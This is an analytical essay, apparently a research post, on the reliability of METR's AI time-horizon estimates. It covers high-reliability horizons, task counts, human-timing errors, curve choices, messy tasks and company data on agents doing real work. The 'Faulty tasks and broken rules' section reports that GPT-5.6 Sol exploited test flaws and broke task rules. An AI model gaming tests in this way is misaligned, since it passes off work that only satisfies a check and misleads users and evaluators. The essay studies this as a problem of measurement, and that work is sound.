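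Moss first concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and so overstate current abilities by about a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied that the method is closer to measuring average success across tasks of a given length. The researcher said that METR fits its curve to all of the runs without calculating how hard each task is relative to others of its length, so the hard tasks already lower the curve. Moss accepted that the original description of the method was wrong, but did not accept that METR's figure is a proper average.

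The reply is convincing about the definition, but a large disagreement remains about the length of the 80% horizon. For what the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes using the typical-task definition and 5 minutes using the average definition, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the average definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. The statistician suspects that Moss's horizons are so short because Moss treats rough estimates of human times as exact, which makes timing errors look like differences in difficulty. Moss agrees that this could be the reason, and thinks estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

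A user giving an agent an unfamiliar task wants the average, because they don't know whether the task is unusually hard. The typical horizon would suit someone who could recognise unusually hard tasks and assign them to people.

A 99% average success rate is harder to reach than a 99% success rate on typical tasks, because the tasks an agent always fails must make up less than 1% of the total. An agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time on typical tasks would still miss the target if it always failed one task in fifty.

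### Whether horizons at different levels grow together

On its time horizon page, METR argues that because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, horizons at higher success rates should too. This must be true if β stays constant, because the horizon at success rate q is then h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of h for any given q. Similarly, Moss's typical and average horizons grow in parallel because the model assumes the same variation in difficulty for every AI system.

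Giving all AI systems the same slope improves predictions, which is some evidence for a constant β. But Fithian and Nguyen's tests covered overall accuracy and success rates around 50% and 80%, so they would probably miss a change that matters only near 99%.

Small changes in β shift the time horizon much more at high reliability. If β gradually fell from 1 to 0.8, the 80% horizon would lose half a doubling relative to the 50% horizon, or about two months of progress at one doubling every four months. Nobody could confidently detect that loss in METR's data. The 99% horizon would lose 1.7 doublings, or more than six months.

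A small share of tasks that an agent always fails would make high reliability even harder to infer. If 2% of tasks at every length were also impossible for the agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, its 50% horizon would drop from 120 to 114 minutes and its 80% horizon from 21 to 19 minutes. But it would no longer have a 99% horizon, because it couldn't succeed on more than 98% of tasks of any length. Even if the other two horizons kept doubling every four months, the agent wouldn't have a 99% horizon until the share of impossible tasks fell below 1%.

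#### The measured 80% horizons

METR's published figures also cast some doubt on the idea that the 50% and 80% horizons move together:

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | original | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | original | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026 | current | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
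| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | current | 14 hours 30 minutes | 63 minutes | 14 |

(The two Opus measurements predate METR's correction of its fitting procedure in March 2026. METR has since measured stronger models, so the last row is not the current frontier.)

The change of suite may explain part of the rise in the ratio, since GPT-4 already had a ratio of about six on the current suite. But both Opus models were measured on the current suite, and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew 2.7-fold while the 80% horizon grew 1.5-fold. The commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* who noticed this divergence found it strange, because the two horizons had historically moved together. The divergence could still be noise, since Kwa's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite runs from under two hours to more than twenty. The fitting problem he describes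 could also produce such a gap if Opus 4.6 improved mostly on long tasks.

METR's curve is unreliable when extended to 99% success. The ratios imply a β of about 0.68 for Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Opus 4.6. With those values, the 99% horizon falls from 23 seconds for Opus 4.5 to 9 seconds for Opus 4.6. The newer, stronger model is unlikely to have become less reliable on very short tasks. More likely, fitting the curve to its results on long tasks made the curve less accurate for short ones.

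Models can also rank differently depending on the success rate required. Before GPT-5, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work has grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

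### What a direct test of 99% would need

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks. METR says most of these tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It also says broken tasks and choices of method would affect a 99% horizon much more than a 50% one. In a note, Kwa estimates that about 300 highly diverse tasks would be needed in each range of lengths.

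An evaluator would need 299 independent successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. This is because an agent with a true success rate of 99% completes n tasks in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the agent failed once, the evaluator would need 473 tasks in total. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would fail at least one of the 299 tasks about a quarter of the time.

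Running the same tasks more times can't replace testing on more tasks. Suppose an evaluator has only 50 tasks, and the agent always fails on 1% of the tasks it will meet in use. There is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that the 50 include none of the tasks it fails, and running each one a thousand times wouldn't change that. Repeated runs can only show whether the agent does a particular task reliably. For one recurring task with unchanging conditions, 299 runs without a failure would be enough to show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

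Covering only task lengths from one minute to one hour, with a new group of tasks at each doubling, would take about 1,800 tasks, roughly eight times METR's entire suite. Timing people would be a large part of the cost. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, according to Fithian and Nguyen, so 300 eight-hour tasks could take up to 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

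The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, Kwa points out, no model could score above 98% and METR would have to estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Even if one task in a thousand were faulty, a set of 300 would have a 26% chance of containing at least one faulty task. Evaluators could check each failure by hand and discard the faulty tasks, but they would also have to check a sample of the successes, because a scoring program can accept bad work.

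It also isn't clear what should count as a failure when an agent works for hours or days. An agent might corrupt its notes in the second hour, recover in the third and deliver a correct result in the fifth. Rabanser and colleagues list how to define "survival" for such agents as an open question, and note that existing benchmarks cover episodes lasting minutes.

A company with one specific use in mind can measure an agent's reliability more easily than METR can. If it wants an agent to process supplier invoices, it can run the agent on several hundred past invoices and compare the results with what its staff entered. The test covers the tasks the agent will meet, in roughly the right proportions, and the staff have already produced the answers needed for comparison. The success rate would apply only to similar invoices, and could fall if a new supplier used an unfamiliar format.

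## How much of the unevenness is measurement error

Some of the unevenness in agents' results comes from the tests. If METR lists a task at two hours but it takes people eight, an agent that fails it will look more erratic than it is. But a wrong human time can't make an agent solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. When runs of the same task under the same conditions end differently, the cause is usually the agent's own inconsistency, and occasionally a fault in the software that runs the test.

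That inconsistency adds little to the error in a measured horizon. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.65, as in the ten-task example, and the agent attempts each task six times, the variance of its success rate on a randomly chosen task is proportional to 0.65 + 0.35/6, or about 0.71. Random variation between runs (0.35/6) makes up only 8% of this, and the rest comes from which tasks are in the suite. Even an unlimited number of runs per task would narrow the confidence interval for the average success rate by only about 4%.

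METR's confidence intervals account for chance in both the selection of tasks and the outcome of each run. METR draws task families at random from its suite, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, with repeats allowed. It fits a success curve to the sample to get a horizon, and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of these horizons, so it shows roughly what METR might have found with a different set of similar tasks. As METR notes, the interval overstates how much a horizon would change if the agent attempted the same tasks again.

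### Too few long tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve so much of it that few failures remain to show where their ability ends. Without those failures, the data hardly limit how long the horizon could be:

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
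|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | current | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | current | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | current | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The Opus 4.6 figures are those Lee (2026) found on METR's website in April and reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's first published estimate was 14.5 hours. The two Opus 4.5 rows suggest that extra tasks help, since the current suite has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the original.

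The two-hour range had the same problem in 2025. That November, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* criticized people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from the 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

A simplified example shows how much one task can matter. Suppose all 14 tasks take people exactly two hours, the agent either always or never solves each one, and β stays at 0.8. If the agent solves a share s of the tasks, its horizon is 2 × (s/(1 − s))^1.25 hours.

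| Tasks solved out of 14 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58 minutes |
| 6 | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 7 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| 9 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Solving one more task lengthens the horizon by 43%, and solving two more doubles it. METR's real estimates also use shorter and longer tasks, which usually makes them more stable, but a few odd results on those tasks can also distort them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours.

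Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks, out of 228, that METR has published. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

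Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite. Opus 4.5 succeeded in half of its attempts to repair the language model whose embeddings had been scrambled, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thinks the model is unusually good at optimisation problems, such as the RE-Bench tasks. Its success on them is therefore probably genuine, but they have a large effect on a number that people read as a measure of general software skill.

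Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A suite with many easy long tasks will make all of them look better. Even so, Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Errors in human times

METR's human times are also uncertain. According to Fithian and Nguyen, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate because METR could not get valid times from people attempting them. For the rest, METR usually averages only a few successful attempts.

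Barry estimated that about 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true time, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging the times from four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.65. A task listed at two hours could easily take from 30 minutes to 8 hours if the time is an estimate, but more like 1 hour 15 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes if four people completed it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

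Errors in the listed task lengths make agents look more uneven than they are. With a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, an agent would complete a 30-minute task 75% of the time and an eight-hour task 25% of the time. If METR had listed both tasks at two hours, the difference in success rates would look like unexplained unevenness.

A rough calculation shows how much of the unevenness might come from errors in human times. Moss estimates that one standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length is equivalent to a 4.7-fold difference in length. In Barry's analysis, one standard deviation of error is a factor of 2.86 for an estimated time and about 1.48 for an average of four people's times. Comparing the squared logarithms of these factors suggests that the errors would account for about 46% of the variation in difficulty among tasks with estimated times, but only about 6% among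 tasks that four people completed.

Both percentages are approximate because they combine two separate analyses. They suggest that most of the unevenness on well-timed tasks is real, but that measurement error could account for nearly half of the unevenness on the longest tasks, because METR estimated the times of 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The errors can also bias the horizon itself. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many overestimates, because an upward error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizons of models near the limit of the suite. To estimate by how much, Barry added artificial errors of increasing size to the human times, measured how the horizon responded, and extended the trend backwards to zero error. The adjustment reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but did not substantially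 change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Extending a trend in this way is unreliable, though, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the leading models.

#### Who supplied the times

Random errors partly cancel out across tasks, but a bias in the choice of people would not. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people who supplied the HCAST times came mainly from METR employees' professional networks. The 2025 study used only 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considers the group far too small and uniform to represent software engineers in general.

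He also thinks it bizarre that METR paid people by the hour, since slower workers earned more. But bonuses for speed countered the incentive to work slowly. Witkin reports that the fastest person to complete a task received a bonus of their hourly rate multiplied by the average time. On a task that takes two hours on average, taking an extra hour would earn one more hour's pay but could forfeit a bonus worth two. Someone with a better than even chance of being fastest would lose money on average by doing this. The bonuses weaken the objection, though they don't show how people behaved.

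METR does not claim that its times represent the average engineer. According to its time horizon page, most of the professionals it recruited had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI developers, would be faster. He argues that applying the same conventions to every task mattered more than the choice of conventions. If every human time were double what it should be, every model's horizon would also be double, but the rate of progress would not change.

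Other choices would make the human times longer. Kwa says that using an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean would increase them by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that would make long tasks look shorter relative to short ones.

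Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to treat a two-hour horizon as exactly two hours of an ordinary engineer's work. It's a weaker objection to comparing models, because METR uses the same human completion times for all of them.

Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some solutions, because solutions to about a third of the full HCAST set are available online. Barry's recalculation without the tasks METR has published suggests that those tasks don't inflate most models' 50% horizons much, but it could not detect memorised solutions to the remaining tasks.

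### The choice of curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every agent's success appear to fall more gradually with task length than it did. For the strongest models, whose results lie near the end of the suite, a more gradual curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

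Barry tried 11 alternatives to METR's standard curve. One gave all models the same slope. Another multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivially easy tasks. Several assumed no particular formula, including one that averaged the results on tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

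The standard curve is sensitive to easy tasks because it predicts near-certain success on them. If a model fails a few, the best-fitting curve becomes much shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. To show this, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

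The table collects Barry's results for Opus 4.6, all using METR's standard curve:

| Change to the data or analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| No public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No public tasks, and adjustment for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

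The lowest figure is close to the bottom of METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the reasonable changes Barry tried also lowered the estimate, so 12 hours looks more likely to be too high than too low for this set of tasks. But Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Tools, prompts and budgets

An agent's results depend partly on the software around the model, the prompts it receives, and how much time and text it can use. If an agent reaches its limit on time or text, METR counts the run as a failure even if the agent was about to finish, so staff check whether the limit was high enough. A fault in the set-up can make an agent fail the same task on every run, which looks the same as a lack of ability.

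METR measured the effect of the surrounding software when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect. It used the tasks of the original suite for both:

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

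GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, so its prompts or tools probably suited them slightly better. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer with Inspect, but the difference in its success rates was not statistically significant. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. So changing the software moved these horizons by about a third at most, and some of that was chance. METR had configured both set-ups carefully, though, and a poorly chosen one could distort the results more.

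### Faulty tasks and broken rules

Scoring programs can also be wrong. When METR replaced its original suite, it removed or redefined 55 tasks, about a third of the total. It generally did so because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily get a good score without doing the work.

Every agent will always fail a task that wrongly rejects correct solutions. Some of the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 never solved may have had this fault, because METR's example of how often GPT-5's runs agreed uses the model's time horizon from the original task suite.

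Deciding what counts as success can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the current suite. The model exploited flaws in the tests or broke the tasks' rules at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted runs with rule-breaking | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
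|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out entirely | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the affected runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

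Each method rests on a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had followed the rules. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would not have solved those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have. For a user who needs the work done properly, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three estimates, because a solution that only satisfies the test is useless to them. But that figure may understate what the model could do within the rules. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how much the model breaks the rules.

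### What more tasks would cure

Adding tasks would mainly reduce the error from having a small sample. On a logarithmic scale, the width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent tasks. Reducing a factor-of-two error to a factor of 1.4 therefore takes about four times as many tasks, and near-copies of existing tasks would help less. To measure stronger models, many of the new tasks would have to be longer than any in the current suite.

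Timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000, even if every attempt succeeded. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for such a task.

Estimating the times is cheaper, and the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in their November 2026 update have much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. Failures on longer tasks can again put an upper limit on a horizon. But if the estimates are consistently twice as long as they should be, adding more estimated tasks will not correct the bias. It also will not settle how to count a run in which the agent exploits the test.

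Adding more tasks also wouldn't make the agents more consistent. With ten thousand perfectly timed two-hour tasks, METR could measure GPT-5's average success rate to within about one percentage point, but GPT-5's results on repeated runs of the same task would vary as much as before.

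## Performance on real work compared with test tasks

Users want to know how often agents complete real work. More test tasks would give a more precise success rate for test tasks, but even an exact rate can differ from the rate on real work. Two hours of office work may come with incomplete instructions, no program to check the result, and files that other people are editing.

Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people, that goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work is good. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. A program scores every test task, no test task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Citing this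 list, Witkin calls many of the tasks "extremely unrealistic" and concludes that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion follows only if the differences greatly affect agents' performance, which METR tried to measure.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues drew up 16 features that they expected to make real tasks harder than test tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Four of them are:

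- Irreversible mistakes: there is more than a 20% chance that a fairly weak professional would permanently reduce their achievable score in the first half of their working time.
- No way to check: the agent can't test its answer or see its score without doing substantial extra work.
- A changing environment: things that matter to the task change even if the agent does nothing.
- Unstated requirements: a result can meet every written condition and still be useless. An agent asked to train a good small language model might produce one that scores well but takes a minute to write each word fragment.

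Two contractors and a researcher labelled METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving each task one point for each of 16 properties expected to make real work harder for AI than test tasks. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. For an agent with a β of 0.8, that is about the same as making a task near its horizon 1.5 times as long. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

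If success rates fall in a straight line as messiness rises, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks with average messiness would complete about 76% of those with no messy features and 11% of those with eight. The line can't continue much beyond eight, because it reaches zero at a score of about 9.4. METR's data therefore can't show how often agents would succeed at something as messy as a research paper.

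Progress was about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This is good evidence that progress on tidy tasks carries over to moderately messy ones, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to jobs messier than any in the suite.

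The scores may also exaggerate how much messiness matters. Kwa and colleagues chose features they thought would be hard for the models of the time, and they warn that the scores may work less well for models released much later.

The effect of a particular feature of a task on an agent's performance is also hard to predict. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents and made it messier by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names and no longer telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the name used in the document was "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the phrase,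 it searched more broadly. With only about a hundred runs across both versions, the improvement could be chance, but there was no sign of the drop that would be expected from the longer human time.

### When people judge the results

Automatic scoring can also make agents look more useful than they are, because work that passes a program's checks may still need changes before anyone can use it. Kwa and colleagues examined this with five issues, which were real requests for fixes and improvements, from one of METR's own software projects. METR did not filter the issues for whether a program could check the result, and it split one that contained two separate jobs.

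GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each job, usually at least five times. The project's maintainers then reviewed the results as they would a colleague's work. They scored a change 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Outside contractor's time and score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
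|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: create a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes (1) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8: correct a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes (0.25) | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (1), on a slightly different version | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: write comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes (0.75) | 0 | 0 |

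GPT-4o averaged 0.35 on the first issue and close to zero on the rest. All three models are long out of date, but the human times are still informative. Issue 11 was the simplest job for the maintainers, yet no model produced an acceptable result in about 30 runs. The contractor took an hour and a half on it, which makes it look much harder.

Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers. The models did about as well as their results on METR's test tasks would predict when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse when it was based on the maintainers' times. This supports METR's comparison of its two-hour tasks to two hours of a new hire's or contractor's work. However, contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working code base.

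It is unclear how long a newcomer would need for a job that takes an insider two hours. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, the answer is 10 to 36 hours. But in the four cases that METR timed, the contractor needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the job took the maintainer 5 minutes or 20, as one would expect if learning the project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. If that time is 80 minutes, a newcomer would need only 3 hours 20 minutes for the two-hour job.

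The table shows what each possibility would mean for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.8.

| Task | Newcomer's time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour test task | 2 hours | 81% |
| Two hours of an insider's work, with a fixed cost of 80 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 74% |
| Two hours of an insider's work, if newcomers take 5 times as long | 10 hours | 54% |
| Two hours of an insider's work, if newcomers take 18 times as long | 36 hours | 29% |

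Four timings are too few to show which row is right, especially since one of the contractors produced work that still needed changes. None of the rows accounts for messiness. But an agent that completes four-fifths of two-hour test tasks could plausibly complete anywhere from less than a third to three-quarters of the jobs that take an insider two hours.

The maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each run. At that rate, an agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save them any work on a 5-minute job, compared with about 18% of the time on a 20-minute job, although easier issues were usually quicker to review. Scores from different maintainers correlated at about 0.9, while scores from different contractors correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, which suggests that judging whether work is usable requires knowing the project.

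Five issues are too few to estimate how much automatic scoring overstates success. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a forthcoming study of the same question, based on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

### Work that depends on judgement

The maintainers could at least agree on whether a change to their software was acceptable. Other work has no such standard, or none that anyone can apply quickly. For example, it may take months to find out whether a researcher chose a good question. Developers also find it harder to train models on work they can't score.

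Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also improving at designing tests. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If METR's researchers still found none of the designs useful, the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. The ratings are also too coarse for calculating a growth rate to compare with the time horizon's. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to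 establish.

The same limitation affects measurements inside companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as before, but warned that an index of easily verified tasks may overstate the real improvement.

### What companies report about their own work

AI companies can observe agents doing jobs that their staff actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

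| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. An agent with that horizon and a β of 0.8 would complete about 75% of three-hour test tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own tasks that took about three hours.

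Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring may be easier partly because people doing it spend much of their time waiting, so a long task can involve few decisions.

The results also depend on what counts as doing a task alone. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported in September that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Those results were useful to the researchers, but they don't show that an agent could have done the work unattended.

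### Are real-work horizons shorter and slower to grow?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about AI's present abilities and future growth. From OpenAI's data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure is about 9 minutes for Google, which published similar data when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam expects the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, to be 33 times longer on METR's scale than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

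Those multiples imply horizons of roughly nine and six hours. Naam estimated these from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. METR did not measure them. The measured figure Naam quotes is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure instead reduces the gaps to 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. These smaller gaps are probably underestimates, because newer models should have longer horizons, but they depend less on extrapolation.

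#### Timing

Part of the gap could arise because METR's times come from newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may be for people who already know the company's systems. METR's contractors needed 69 to 113 minutes for jobs that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. If OpenAI's 16-minute tasks also took newcomers 69 to 113 minutes, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between five- and eightfold.

Naam acknowledges this problem and notes that experts may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a threefold gap. But messiness could explain a gap of that size. By METR's 2025 estimate, adding two messy features to a task near an agent's 80% horizon makes it about as hard as a task almost three times longer.

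#### Scoring

Unclear instructions and broken tools would reduce success at every task length, which would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Suppose one in ten otherwise successful runs fails for such a reason. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, this would cut the 50% horizon by a quarter, to 91 minutes, and the 80% horizon by more than half, from 21 minutes to 9. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and reports that the overall conclusions change little. But a small error in that adjustment could still change the 16-minute figure considerably.

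#### Selection

METR gives every model the same tasks, but in a company the mix of tasks changes as staff learn what agents can do. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing code to run models, it would succeed 52% of the time at OpenAI's success rates for the two kinds of work. If researchers then trusted it with more code, so that monitoring was a fifth of its work, its success rate would drop to 36% without any change in ability.

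Researchers probably give better agents harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. They may also hold back tasks that they expect an agent to fail, which would make current success rates look too high. OpenAI's averages don't separate these effects from changes in ability.

#### Growth

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. Google published figures for only one period, so this argument depends on a few months of data from one company.

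OpenAI's figures for March and October look different at the 50% level. Two success rates are enough to determine METR's success curve. For task length, the table uses the geometric midpoint of each group's range, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

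The 50% horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, doubles about every five months, not much slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, but the 80% horizon barely grows. Success improved most on the longer tasks, so the curve of success rate against task length became shallower. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% is therefore compatible with rapid growth at 50%.

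The 80% figures in this calculation are very uncertain because they describe tasks far shorter than those used to fit the curve. If agents had completed 34% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes instead of 16. A company that tracked success on 10- to 30-minute tasks could measure growth at the 80% level directly.

#### The case for the test trend

METR's trend could hold for real work even if horizons there are much shorter than on tests. If the gap stays constant, agents will reach any given horizon later on real work, but horizons will double just as quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam accepts this reasoning and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

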